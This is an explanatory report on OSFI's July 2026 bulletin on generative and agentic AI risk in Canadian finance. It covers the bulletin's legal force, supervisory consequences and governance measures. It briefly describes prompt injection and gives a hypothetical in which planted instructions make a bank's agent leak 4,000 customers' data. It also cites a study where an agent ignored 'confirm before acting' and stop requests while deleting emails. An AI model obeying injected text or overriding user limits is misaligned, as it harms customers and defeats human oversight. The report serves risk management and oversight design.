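# OSFI's July 2026 bulletin on the risks of generative and agentic AI in Canadian finance

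## What OSFI published on 13 July 2026, and what led to it

On 13 July 2026 the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Canada's federal prudential regulator, posted *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short bulletin on the risks that these two kinds of AI bring to banks, insurers and similar firms. It lists 33 measures under six headings. An earlier OSFI bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated April, deals mainly with attackers who have access to the most capable new models. Both belong to a series of technology risk bulletins. On its *Technology Risk Bulletin* page, OSFI describes the contents of the series as sound practices that institutions may apply at their discretion.

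### OSFI and the firms it supervises

A prudential regulator checks whether financial firms are sound, meaning that a bank can repay its depositors and an insurer can pay its claims. OSFI's *Developing Financial Sector Resilience in a Digital World* describes the regulator's remit as supervising firms to determine whether they are in sound financial condition and meeting their requirements. A separate federal body, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC), oversees how firms treat their customers.

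OSFI wrote the July bulletin for the firms it calls "institutions". The entry for its technology and cyber guideline in OSFI's *Guidance library* lists them as banks, Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers, life insurance and fraternal companies, property and casualty insurers, and trust and loan companies. OSFI also supervises federally regulated pension plans, but it counts those separately.

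This remit includes software because a bank whose systems fail may be unable to take deposits or make payments, even if its balance sheet is healthy. OSFI sets out what it expects of institutions in guidelines. Guideline B-13 covers technology and cyber risk, B-10 covers risk from outside suppliers, and E-21 covers operational resilience, the ability to keep critical services running through a disruption. All three predate the 2026 bulletins and apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

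### How widely the sector uses AI

The newest official figures cover a wider group than OSFI's institutions. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) draws on a survey that ran from early April to early May 2026 and received 9,251 responses. In finance and insurance, 40.4% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, up from 31.7% a year earlier. The share for all businesses was 19.2%, and only information and cultural industries ranked higher than finance and insurance, at 42.3%. Among the finance and insurance businesses that used AI, 38.8% used large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which is roughly one in six of all businesses in the sector.

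These are percentages of businesses, so a small insurance brokerage counts as much as a national bank. Across the economy, 27.8% of businesses with 100 or more employees reported use, compared with 19.9% of those with one to four, so the sector figure probably understates use among the large banks and insurers that OSFI supervises.

Surveys of workers give different numbers again. HRD's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year* reports a Statistics Canada finding that 38% of workers in finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing had used generative AI in the previous twelve months. NCFA's *OSFI and GRI Workshops Reveal What Regulated AI Needs* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 72% for AI use at work in financial services, taken from the final report of workshops that OSFI ran with the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto research body. The two figures are hard to compare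 because the first is for generative AI in a group of industries that includes real estate, while the second is for AI of any kind and is reported second-hand.

OSFI's own counts are older. It and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) sent institutions a voluntary questionnaire in December 2023, and their *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*, published in 2024, put AI use at about 30% of institutions in 2019 and 50% in 2023. The report's 70% figure for 2026, which still circulates, was a forecast based on what institutions said they planned. Many other regulators also lack data on AI adoption. Global News reported a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which only 24% of financial authorities collected it.

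According to OSFI and FCAC, institutions were already using AI in underwriting, claims management, algorithmic trading, credit decisions and fraud detection by the time of the questionnaire. Most institutions, especially the smaller ones, were still prototyping generative AI. According to a Reuters report that GDN Online carried in July 2026, Royal Bank of Canada, TD Bank and BMO had since moved from experiments to chatbots and internal tools, and expected to earn millions from their AI investments.

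### Generative AI, frontier AI and AI agents

Generative AI produces content, such as text, code or images, in response to a request. In a bank, it may summarise a contract, draft a letter to a customer or suggest code. Its best-known weakness is hallucination, which is output that reads well but is false.

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. A model at the frontier this spring may be ordinary by next spring, even if it has lost none of its abilities. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault makes this point in *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* and concludes that governance cannot focus only on the newest releases.

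An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out steps using software tools, with limited human direction. OSFI calls such systems "agentic".

Suppose a customer complains that a shop charged her card $240 twice. A language model on its own can only draft a reply. To make an agent, a developer writes a program that connects the model to three tools, which look up transactions, search the bank's refund rules and issue refunds. The program sends the model the complaint, the goal and a description of the tools. The model outputs a request to look up the transactions. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then outputs a request to search the rules. The program runs that search and sends back the result in the same way. After a few rounds, the model outputs an instruction to refund $240, the program issues the refund, and a final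 output from the model marks the task as finished.

The model is the same one that could only draft a letter, but the tools and the repeated loop turn its text into actions, even when the text is wrong. If the customer in fact bought two items at the same price, and the model's output treats them as one charge made twice, the bank pays out money it does not owe, possibly before any employee has seen the case. This is the kind of error OSFI means when it warns that agentic AI can amplify the risks of generative AI by acting on faulty outputs. To reduce the risk, a bank could withhold the refund tool, cap the refund amount, or have the program wait for an employee's approval before any payment.

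### From the April meeting to the July posting

The events that led to the two bulletins began in early April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic* that, according to the company, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large technology firms and the bank JPMorgan Chase so that they could search their own products for flaws. The same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent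 meeting about the model.

Canada's banks and authorities met on Friday 10 April. The fullest account is a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). They met through the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, a public-private partnership led by the Bank of Canada that coordinates the sector's response to serious operational incidents. The Bank's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* page lists among the members OSFI, the finance department, the operators of the main payment and securities systems, the six largest banks and the Quebec cooperative Desjardins. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that executives had met to share information and views, and that no active or imminent threat was under discussion.

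OSFI told Bloomberg at the time that it did not plan short-term changes to its guidelines in response to the new threat. It said it would keep working with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal government's technical authority on cyber security, to share information about threats and mitigation. The April and July bulletins are consistent with that statement, since both refer institutions to guidelines already in force.

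Four days after the meeting, OSFI (2026) published its priorities for the year in the Annual Risk Outlook for 2026–2027. It ranked mortgages first, followed by exposure to lenders and funds outside the banking system, and then funding and liquidity. AI came under a fourth heading, "other risks", along with cyber, third-party and several further risks. OSFI noted that institutions were adopting complex AI systems, which could bring material benefits but also created more points of vulnerability. It planned cyber resilience tests and targeted technology reviews for the year. The central bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, spoke more urgently that week. On 17 April, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks* (2026) reported his view that global financial systems had to face the risks of rapid advances in models like Mythos.

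On 29 April OSFI emailed the chief technology officers, chief information security officers and chief risk officers of institutions across the industry, including the big banks and insurers. The email named Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Stanciuc (2026) remarked on this in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, because regulators seldom name products. OSFI wrote that models of this kind "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation".

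The public learned of the email in July. Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request, the procedure for requesting records from Canadian federal bodies, according to its story *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026). OSFI had blacked out part of the text under the access-to-information law. Reuters sent OSFI questions in the week before 13 July, and OSFI posted the July bulletin on its website on Monday 13 July. Balu does not explain the timing. In its emailed reply to Reuters, OSFI described its approach as technology-neutral and said it focused on how institutions govern and manage the risks of using a technology.

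It was still unclear which Canadian banks, if any, were using Mythos. The federal government said it had access through Project Glasswing, according to GDN Online, while some banks referred questions to their industry association. Bruce Ross, head of AI at Royal Bank of Canada, had said in June that the industry was building its own AI defences. In July, Anthropic made a version of the previously restricted model generally available under the name Fable 5, according to McCarthy Tétrault.

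OSFI returned to the subject in October. Chouiekh (2026) reported in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* that OSFI was considering minimum standards. A day later, The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026) described an autumn risk update that focused on frontier AI.

### When the April bulletin became public

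OSFI's web page for the April bulletin gives only the month, and no available record shows which day it appeared. Institutions very probably received the bulletin, or a version of it, on 29 April, because OSFI's email of that day uses the words "this bulletin" and its sentence about compressed timeframes closely matches one in the introduction to the public text. The public may have had to wait longer. Reuters treated the rest of the email as hidden and mentioned no public copy, which would be a little surprising if the same advice had been on OSFI's website since April. But the reporter may have missed the page, or the redacted passages may differ from the published ones.

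Another document with a similar title has added to the confusion. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote ITSAP.10.050, the guidance on frontier AI that McCarthy Tétrault says OSFI published in May 2026. OSFI credits it to the Centre in the April bulletin's list of links, and dates it April 2026. The law firm's May date therefore does not settle when OSFI's bulletin came out, and the passages the firm quotes from the "Frontier AI Guidance" are the Centre's advice to organisations in general.

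### Two bulletins, two directions of risk

The April bulletin starts with how quickly attackers can exploit software flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an intruder can use, an exploit is the means of using it, and a patch is the supplier's repair. Many institutions scan their systems periodically and install patches on a fixed cycle. If the cycle is monthly, a flaw discovered the day after patching may stay open for four weeks. That delay was tolerable so long as attackers also needed time to write an exploit. OSFI warns that a model such as Mythos Preview can find flaws, link several of them into one attack and produce the exploits at machine speed. It says many institutions on traditional cycles could then be attacked at nearly the same time.

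Most of April's 17 measures follow from this. OSFI suggests faster patching, an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind critical operations, login methods that resist phishing, and barriers inside the network to contain intruders when a patch can't be installed immediately. It also recommends using AI to detect and respond to attacks, reasoning that institutions without it could fall further behind attackers who have it. Under a separate heading, OSFI notes that frequent patches can cause outages, so institutions that patch faster also need to streamline their testing and strengthen their backups.

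In July the institution's own AI moves to the centre. OSFI now asks what happens when an employee pastes client data into a chatbot, when a coding assistant produces insecure code, or when an agent holds more access than its task requires. The six headings are these:

- "Enhance governance and strategic accountability" concerns who owns each AI system, how well senior managers understand it and how far it may act alone.
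- "Maintain information and decision integrity" deals with hallucinations and leaks of data, and OSFI's advice is to restrict inputs to approved sources and to keep a person accountable for important decisions.
- "Controlled software development and changes" extends an institution's ordinary testing and change controls to code that AI writes and to the AI systems themselves, and adds approval checkpoints, where a system must stop until an authorised person approves a high-risk action.
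- "Control AI agent autonomy and access" applies least privilege to agents, so that each has its own identity and only the access its task requires, and staff can trace what it did.
- "Embed AI into cyber security operations" combines the use of AI for defence with preparation for attacks on AI, such as prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction.
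- "Increase resilience and manage third-party risk" covers outages and concentration risk, the danger that arises when many processes or institutions depend on the same few suppliers.

| | April bulletin | July bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026; day of publication unknown | 13 July 2026 |
| AI model in the text | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Main concern | Outside attackers who move faster | The institution's own use of generative AI and agents |
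| Headings and measures | 4 headings, 17 measures | 6 headings, 33 measures |
| Guidelines cited | B-13, B-10, E-21 | The same three, plus E-23 on model risk and the Corporate Governance Guideline |

The two bulletins overlap somewhat. April's governance measures already include limits on what AI may do on its own, and July's fifth heading continues April's advice on defence, including the use of frontier models to speed up patching. Several controls appear in both bulletins but address different threats. Access restrictions, for example, are meant in April to contain an intruder who has broken in, and in July to contain an agent that the institution itself installed, which may act wrongly through error or because an outsider has manipulated it. An institution that followed the April advice would already have some of the controls in the July bulletin, but it would still have to decide which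 identity and permissions each agent gets, which the April bulletin barely addresses.

The shift also shows in the reading lists at the end of each bulletin. In April OSFI linked to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities and to an industry advisory on AI-enabled discovery of vulnerabilities. In July it replaced those links with a profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and two publications about weaknesses in language-model applications and agents from OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security.

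OSFI's wording also softened between April and July. In April it wrote "we expect" when it asked institutions to ensure that their governance frameworks address emerging threats, and it cited the principles in B-13 and E-21 that the expectation comes from. The July bulletin instead says institutions "can assess" whether their frameworks are adequate, and it uses "can" to introduce the measures under all six headings.

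## What force the bulletin has

The July bulletin creates no legal duty. On the index page for the series, OSFI writes that technology risk bulletins "are not regulatory expectations". An institution that adopted none of the bulletin's 33 measures would break no law by that choice. Its supervisor might still raise the matter, because OSFI judges how well each institution controls its risks, and that judgement draws on more than statute. The bulletin's weight depends on how the statutes, OSFI's guidelines, its supervisors' judgement and the sound practices described in its bulletins relate to one another.

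### Statutes and guidelines

Statutes bind institutions directly. The Bank Act governs banks, while insurers and trust and loan companies have their own acts. Section 645 of the Government of Canada's *Bank Act* (2026) lets the Superintendent, who heads OSFI, issue a direction of compliance to a bank that the Superintendent believes is engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice" or is about to be. The direction can order the bank to stop and to repair the damage. Because the section depends on the Superintendent's opinion and names no technology, it could cover a badly controlled AI agent as well as reckless lending.

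The same act, as the Government of Canada sets it out, also provides a milder power, the prudential agreement, in which a bank and the Superintendent agree on steps to improve the bank's soundness or protect it against threats to its integrity or security. Parliament extended OSFI's mandate to cover such threats in 2023. According to Mondaq's *Final OSFI Integrity and Security Guideline Released* (2024), OSFI must now also check whether institutions have adequate policies on them.

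Canada has no general AI statute to add to these powers. The law firm BLG (2025) described a "legislative gap" on AI guardrails, and McCarthy Tétrault's summer 2026 commentary on the bulletin noted that Canada still had no AI-specific laws.

OSFI's *Guidelines and regulatory notices* says that guidelines are not laws, but that OSFI expects institutions to follow them and may increase its scrutiny of those that don't. OSFI usually consults the industry before it issues a guideline, which takes time. For risks that appear quickly, such as a new cyber threat, it can issue a regulatory notice, which is faster because it needs no consultation but still sets clear expectations. OSFI could have issued a notice in April or July but chose a bulletin both times, so lack of time does not explain why the measures are optional.

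### How OSFI enforces a guideline

OSFI works mainly through ratings. Under its *Supervisory Framework*, supervisors assess whether an institution meets the expectations in the guidelines, judge how effective its controls are, and give it an overall risk rating from 1 (minimal risk) to 8. They consider four categories: business risk, financial resilience, operational resilience and risk governance. Technology and cyber risk fall under operational resilience, for which OSFI's key guidelines include B-13, B-10 and E-21.

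All but the smallest institutions also receive a separate rating in each of the four categories, and the overall rating can't be better than the weakest of these. A bank with plenty of capital could therefore receive a poor overall rating because of its technology alone.

The rating determines how far OSFI intervenes. OSFI's *Guide to Intervention for Federally Regulated Deposit-Taking Institutions (DTI)* sets out five stages:

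- **Stage 0, normal (ratings 1 to 4).** Supervisors send letters with findings, the institution replies with an action plan, and OSFI tracks the repairs. A rating of 4 puts the institution on a watchlist.
- **Stage 1, warning (rating 5).** OSFI adds a surcharge to the institution's fees and asks for more information. It may order an outside review or place a monitor on site.
- **Stage 2, material (rating 6).** OSFI is ready to use its formal powers. Its own example is an institution that responds poorly to a major operational disruption, which OSFI could direct to hire an outside expert.
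- **Stage 3, serious (rating 7).** The institution's survival is in serious doubt, or it has persistently failed to protect itself.
- **Stage 4, take control (rating 8).** The Superintendent may take over the institution or its assets.

OSFI says it may act earlier or later than the guide suggests. A bank's stage also affects the premiums it pays to the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation.

Falling short of B-13 carries no fine in itself. OSFI treats the shortfall as a sign of risk and supervises the institution more closely. If the institution's rating drops far enough, it also pays higher fees. Most of this happens out of public view, since OSFI keeps its letters and ratings confidential and the law restricts what institutions may disclose about them.

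### B-13, B-10 and E-21

In the July bulletin, OSFI relies most on Guideline B-13, *Technology and Cyber Risk Management* (OSFI, 2022). OSFI published the guideline on 13 July 2022, exactly four years before the bulletin, and gave institutions until 1 January 2024 to prepare. Its 17 principles are grouped under governance, running technology reliably, and cyber security. OSFI finished it a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and the text does not mention AI, but it does include the "unique risks posed by emerging threats and technologies" among the things an institution's risk framework should consider. OSFI also writes that no single approach suits every institution, so a small trust company need not build the same controls as a national bank.

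OSFI published B-10, its *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline*, on 24 April 2023, and it took effect on 1 May 2024, according to McMillan's *OSFI Releases Final Guideline B-10 Impacting FRFIs Engaging in Business with Third Parties* (2023). The guideline's central idea is that an institution remains accountable for work it hands to an outside supplier. It has 11 principles under six outcomes, and OSFI expects more of an institution when the supplier is critical or the risk is high. For those arrangements, OSFI describes the expectations in the guideline's main section as minimums.

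OSFI's guideline E-21, *Operational Risk Management and Resilience*, starts from the assumption that disruptions will happen. Under it, an institution should identify its critical operations, map what they depend on, decide how much disruption it could withstand, and test whether it would stay within that limit. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline was published on 22 August 2024, with full adherence due by 1 September 2026. An OSFI letter set an earlier deadline of 1 September 2025 for the section that includes change management and data risk. When the July bulletin appeared, institutions had seven weeks to finish putting E-21 into practice before the 2026 deadline, which has now passed.

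### The principles behind each heading

OSFI links each of the July bulletin's six headings to guidelines already in force:

| Heading in the July bulletin | What OSFI cites | Subjects of the cited principles |
|---|---|---|
| Enhance governance and strategic accountability | B-13 Principles 1–3 | Responsible senior officers; technology and cyber strategy; risk framework |
| Maintain information and decision integrity | B-13 Principles 3, 4, 5, 14, 15 | Risk framework; system architecture; asset inventory; finding weaknesses; preventive controls |
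| Controlled software development and changes | B-13 Principles 6–9 | Technology projects; secure development; change control; patching |
| Control AI agent autonomy and access | B-13 Principles 5, 8, 14–16 | Asset inventory; change control; finding weaknesses; preventive controls; detection |
| Embed AI into cyber security operations | B-13 Principles 14–17 | Finding weaknesses; preventive controls; detection; response to cyber incidents |
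| Increase resilience and manage third-party risk | B-13 Principles 11–13; E-21; B-10 outcomes 2–4 | Service monitoring; disaster recovery and its testing; operational resilience; assessing, managing and monitoring suppliers |

OSFI also refers institutions to its Corporate Governance Guideline under the first heading and to Guideline E-23 on model risk under the second. Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027.

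The citations under the last heading are less specific than the rest. OSFI cites E-21 without naming a principle, although it named two in April. It also cites three B-10 outcomes, which together contain nine of that guideline's 11 principles. It omits B-10's outcome 5, which covers standard contracts that institutions have little power to negotiate, and outcome 6, which covers suppliers' technology and cyber operations. Both seem relevant to a bank that buys access to an AI model on the supplier's usual terms.

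The table omits only one of B-13's 17 principles, Principle 10, under which institutions should detect, log, manage, resolve, monitor and report on technology incidents. The omission is odd, because the July measures include writing and testing response plans for AI incidents. OSFI connects those plans to Principle 17, on cyber security incidents. Under Principle 17, OSFI refers readers to the group of principles that includes Principle 10 for the foundations of incident management, so an institution preparing for an attack on its AI would probably still reach Principle 10.

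The gap is more likely to matter when there is no attacker. If the refund agent from the previous section mistakes separate purchases for double charges several hundred times, the bank has a technology incident even though nobody has broken in. OSFI sets out what should follow in Principle 10, including a review of the incident and a search for its root cause. A bank that used the bulletin as its only checklist might prepare for prompt injection but have no plan for an agent that makes mistakes.

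The bulletin's omission of Principle 10 has no legal effect, because B-13 applies in full whether or not OSFI cites every principle in a bulletin. The April bulletin also left out Principle 10.

### "Expect", "should" and "can"

The July bulletin's softer wording matters less than it first appears. In April, besides the "we expect" sentence on governance, OSFI wrote that institutions "should consider" whether key controls still worked fast enough and "should evaluate" their detection and response controls. Each of these sentences came with a reference to B-13 principles that already contained the expectation. The measures listed after them were optional even then, since OSFI introduced them with "can consider". In the April email quoted by GDN Online, OSFI also wrote that institutions "can adopt" the practices.

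The measures had the same status in both bulletins. In April OSFI reminded institutions of its existing expectations and then offered options. In July it dropped most of the reminder and wrote that the options were "consistent with" the principles. The change may be only editorial, because "we expect" fits poorly in a series that OSFI says contains no regulatory expectations.

The July bulletin introduces its measures with "can consider", but the measures themselves begin with "prohibit", "enforce" and "ensure". A reader who skips the introductory sentence could easily mistake them for orders.

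### A lens on old rules, or a preview of new questions

The law firm McCarthy Tétrault calls the July bulletin an "AI-tinted lens on existing OSFI guidelines". On this reading, the bulletin adds no duties and only shows how existing ones apply to new systems. OSFI's earlier statements support this view. In their 2024 report, OSFI and FCAC described the existing guidance on model risk, third parties, cyber security and operational resilience as technology-neutral, and said it already covered many of the prudential concerns that AI raises.

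For many of the technical measures, a supervisor could make the same criticism without the bulletin. B-13 already covers scanning new software for vulnerabilities before release, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. It also covers least privilege, change control and the monitoring of accounts that programs use.

Other measures have less support in OSFI's guidelines. OSFI suggests treating AI output as an input to a decision, not the decision itself, but the B-13 principles it cites for this concern risk frameworks, system architecture, inventories and security. None specifically covers how a loan officer should use a system's answer, so a supervisor would have to rely on the broad expectation that an institution manages the risks of emerging technologies. B-10 covers notice of subcontractors and incidents but has no specific provision for suppliers to disclose their use of AI.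 McCarthy Tétrault's description fits the controls on software and access better than it fits these two measures.

FundMore, which sells lending software, agrees in *OSFI's Agentic AI Bulletin Is a Checklist Disguised as Guidance* (2026) that no new legal duty came into force. But it summarises OSFI's message as "here are the questions we are going to start asking", and predicts that examiners will treat the bulletin's measures as expectations in practice.

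FundMore has a commercial interest in that view, and its post ends by recommending the approach its own products take. FundMore also overstates the bulletin when it says shared service accounts are "officially out". OSFI lists shared credentials as a risk and separate identities for agents as a measure to consider. FundMore also argues that institutions had been receiving these expectations privately since spring. That is doubtful for the expectations about agents, because the April bulletin dealt mostly with outside attackers.

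OSFI's own documents give better support for FundMore's prediction. In B-13, OSFI tells institutions to read the guideline together with "other OSFI guidance, tools and supervisory communications", and on its index page it describes technology risk bulletins as "supervisory communications". It has therefore asked institutions to read the bulletins alongside B-13, though it leaves them free to reject the practices. Questions about the bulletins go to OSFI's Technology Risk Division, which also receives institutions' incident reports. OSFI had already planned targeted technology reviews for the year, where it could naturally raise the subject.

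Supervisors probably ask at least some institutions whether they have read the bulletin and what they have decided to do. There is no public evidence that supervisors go much further and treat all 33 measures as requirements. If they did, OSFI would have had less reason to start considering minimum standards in October. The best evidence would be in the supervisory letters, which are confidential.

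The two readings are compatible, since McCarthy Tétrault describes institutions' obligations and FundMore predicts how supervisors will act. An institution may decline to adopt a measure, but it would be wise to record why.

### If an institution ignores a measure and then has an incident

Suppose a mid-sized bank's customer-service AI agent shares a login with several older programs. The login gives access to far more customer records than the agent needs. Managers read the July bulletin, including its measure on separate identities and least privilege, but don't act on it. Four months later, a fraudster hides instructions in a document attached to a complaint, and the agent sends the details of 4,000 customers to an outside address. Because the programs share a login, the bank takes nine days to find out which one sent the data.

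The bank's most urgent obligation is to report the incident in writing within 24 hours to OSFI's Technology Risk Division and the bank's lead supervisor. This requirement comes from OSFI's *Technology and Cyber Security Incident Reporting* (2021) and isn't specific to AI. The bank can't wait until it knows the cause, but it may mark missing details as not yet available. If it fails to report, OSFI may monitor it more closely, put it on a watchlist or move it to a higher intervention stage.

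OSFI would then assess the bank's controls against B-13. Principle 15 covers the excessive access. Principle 16 covers the nine-day delay, because OSFI expects security logs to be good enough that missing records do not hold up an investigation. The bank would have some room to argue, because even in B-13 OSFI says that institutions should consider least privilege "where feasible". But the bank would need to show that it had considered least privilege, or that it had another control that did the same job.

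OSFI could then point out that it had publicly warned about excessive access and shared credentials four months earlier, which would make it hard for the bank to call the incident unforeseeable. But OSFI could not accuse the bank of breaching the bulletin, which it has told institutions to apply at their discretion.

OSFI would probably send the bank a letter with findings and a deadline for repairs. If the bank fixed the problem promptly, it would probably remain at Stage 0, perhaps with a worse rating for operational resilience. If it delayed, OSFI could move it to Stage 1 and add the surcharge. If it still did not act, the Superintendent could issue a direction of compliance under section 645, on the ground that running the agent this way was an unsafe practice.

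A fine is less likely. According to OSFI's *Guide to Administrative Monetary Penalties*, the Superintendent can impose one only for breaking a provision of the financial statutes that the regulations list, so failing to follow B-13 or a bulletin is not enough. Torys' *OSFI releases guide on administrative monetary penalties* (2026) explains that the guide, which dates from early 2026, is the first in which OSFI has formally set out how it assesses penalties. OSFI has also become stricter, and its *Backgrounder* on the change says it will now issue penalties at lower levels of negligence and harm.

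If the same incident did involve a breach of a listed provision, the bulletin might affect the size of the fine. One sign of negligence that OSFI lists is "failing to consider any relevant instrument" that it issued before the breach. OSFI does not say whether a technology risk bulletin counts as such an instrument. If it does, a bank that never discussed the measure would be in a worse position than one that discussed it, chose a different control and recorded its reasons.

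## Who answers for an AI system, and how people oversee it

OSFI's July bulletin lists six governance measures under its first heading. OSFI is concerned that institutions can adopt AI faster than they adapt their governance, so a system may act with little human oversight before anyone has settled who is responsible for it. In October, OSFI said institutions needed to strengthen governance, controls and testing as AI advances, according to The Canadian Press.

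### The six governance measures

OSFI suggests that institutions improve senior managers' knowledge of AI. It warns that managers who don't understand a system may rely too heavily on the supplier's own assessment of it. This risk is probably greatest at small institutions. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, the final report of its workshops with the Global Risk Institute, notes that larger institutions hold most of the AI expertise and that smaller ones, which often depend more on outside vendors, may have little or none. The report, which records participants' views and is not OSFI guidance, says managers should understand AI well enough to evaluate proposals, allocate resources and fit it into operations.

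The workshop participants wanted board members to learn about AI too. None of the six measures in the July bulletin mentions the board. OSFI refers institutions to its Corporate Governance Guideline for the duties of directors. That guideline covers the role of the board and senior management in promoting a sound risk culture. In April, OSFI had suggested giving boards and senior management timely information on how faster attacks could affect the institution's defences. A director should be able to ask what the bank's refund agent can do without approval and what happened the last time it made a mistake, but doesn't need to know how a language model works.

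Another measure is to align the AI strategy with the institution's risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take) and to set clear escalation triggers, which are thresholds at which staff must take a problem to someone more senior. To use invented figures, a bank might accept that 0.5% of its agent's refunds will be wrong, and require staff to alert the head of customer service at 0.3% and suspend the agent at 0.5%. Without such thresholds, an employee who notices a few bad refunds has to guess whether they matter.

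OSFI also suggests bringing AI into the enterprise risk management framework, through which an institution identifies and adds up all its risks. Otherwise, each department can see only part of a problem. For example, if a supplier updates the model behind the refund agent and refunds become more generous, the teams for supplier risk, model risk and technology risk might each record only a minor fault.

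The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took a similar view in November. The OCC (2026) tells bank examiners in its framework not to treat AI as a separate risk category. It adds that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, which OSFI doesn't ask for either.

OSFI recommends robust oversight of AI suppliers, since an institution may run its agent on a model that another company can change. It also recommends defining who owns each system throughout its lifecycle, which McCarthy Tétrault describes as running from procurement or development to decommissioning.

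The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives more detail on ownership in its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The report recommends that institutions document who is responsible at each stage and have staff who did not build a system monitor it after launch, because they are likely to be more objective. Ownership could easily lapse between stages. By the time a new refund policy makes the agent's instructions outdated, its developers may have moved to another project. Somebody also has to cancel the agent's logins when the bank retires it.

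Along with ownership, OSFI suggests limiting a system's autonomy by deciding which actions it may take alone. The last of the six measures, "AI harnessing" alongside human oversight, is a way to enforce those limits.

### What "AI harnessing" means

OSFI attaches a footnote to the term "AI harnessing", but the footnote's text is missing from the available copy of the bulletin. The closest substitute is the FSB's recommendation of "placing boundaries on AI agents", for example by defining actions that are prohibited or need human approval. This fits OSFI's stated purpose for the measure, to maintain accountability and prevent unintended actions. It also fits engineers' use of "harness" for the program around a model that carries out its requests, like the loop that connected the refund agent to its tools. On this reading, harnessing means placing controls around an AI system to keep its actions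 within set limits, though OSFI's own definition may be broader or narrower.

An instruction to the model is a much weaker control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

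Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It sorts each tool by what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something. For each kind of action, the user sets a rule that tells the program to forward the agent's request, hold it until a person approves, or block it. If no rule applies, or the program can't confidently classify the tool, it asks a person.

Such a program can also make mistakes. Yan's version uses a language model to sort the tools. The model agreed with human reviewers about the main type of action 90% of the time when tested on 100 new, deliberately difficult tools. A tool that can delete files could escape the rule on deletion if it is mislabelled as "read".

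OSFI's measure lists harnessing, human oversight and accountability together, but they are different things. In the refund case, the harness is the code that holds any refund above, say, $500. Human oversight is an employee examining the held refund and deciding what to do with it. The manager is accountable for the agent's results and for the choice of the $500 limit, and the bank is ultimately accountable. OSFI treats accountability as a matter of organisation, grouping it with leadership and organisational structure in the French text of B-13, *Gestion du risque lié aux technologies et du cyberrisque*.

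Any one of these safeguards can fail while the others work. The code may correctly hold a bad refund, but the employee may approve it anyway. An employee may notice that the agent is overpaying by small amounts but have no way to stop it. Or the code may work and the employee may do their job, but nobody revisits a limit that a manager set two years earlier for a different product.

### Approval, monitoring and review afterwards

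People can oversee an action before, during or after it. Approval beforehand is often called "human-in-the-loop". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the American framework, explains the term as review and approval before anyone uses an output or the system carries out an action. (The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", citing a recent executive order.) Such an approval checkpoint can prevent a loss, but it makes the customer wait and takes up an employee's time.

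With monitoring, or "human-on-the-loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches. According to Morrison Foerster, the person needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Intervening in time is harder when the agent is fast. If the refund agent finishes a case in eight seconds, an employee who reads an alert after a minute can stop later cases but not that one. The employee may be able to use a kill switch, which shuts the system down or hands its work back to staff.

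Reviewing an AI system's decisions afterwards can't prevent the first mistake, but it can reveal patterns that a single case would not. One generous refund may look reasonable, but 40 to customers of the same shop suggest a fault or fraud. The FSB recommends periodic spot checks of what generative AI produces. It also lists "contestability", which lets customers appeal AI decisions such as a refused loan.

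The law firm Freshfields counts six forms of oversight in the FSB report, starting with direct human approval of every decision. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the FSB describes what it calls "human-in-command" oversight, in which people decide how much autonomy the system gets, set its guardrails and manage its overall effect. OSFI's approval checkpoints involve people more directly in individual actions, although the FSB also recommends checkpoints for high-risk actions.

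The choice between these forms depends mostly on what could go wrong. The OCC's factors include the consequences of an error, whether the bank can reverse it, how autonomous the system is and how many actions it takes. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

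### How many actions one person can check

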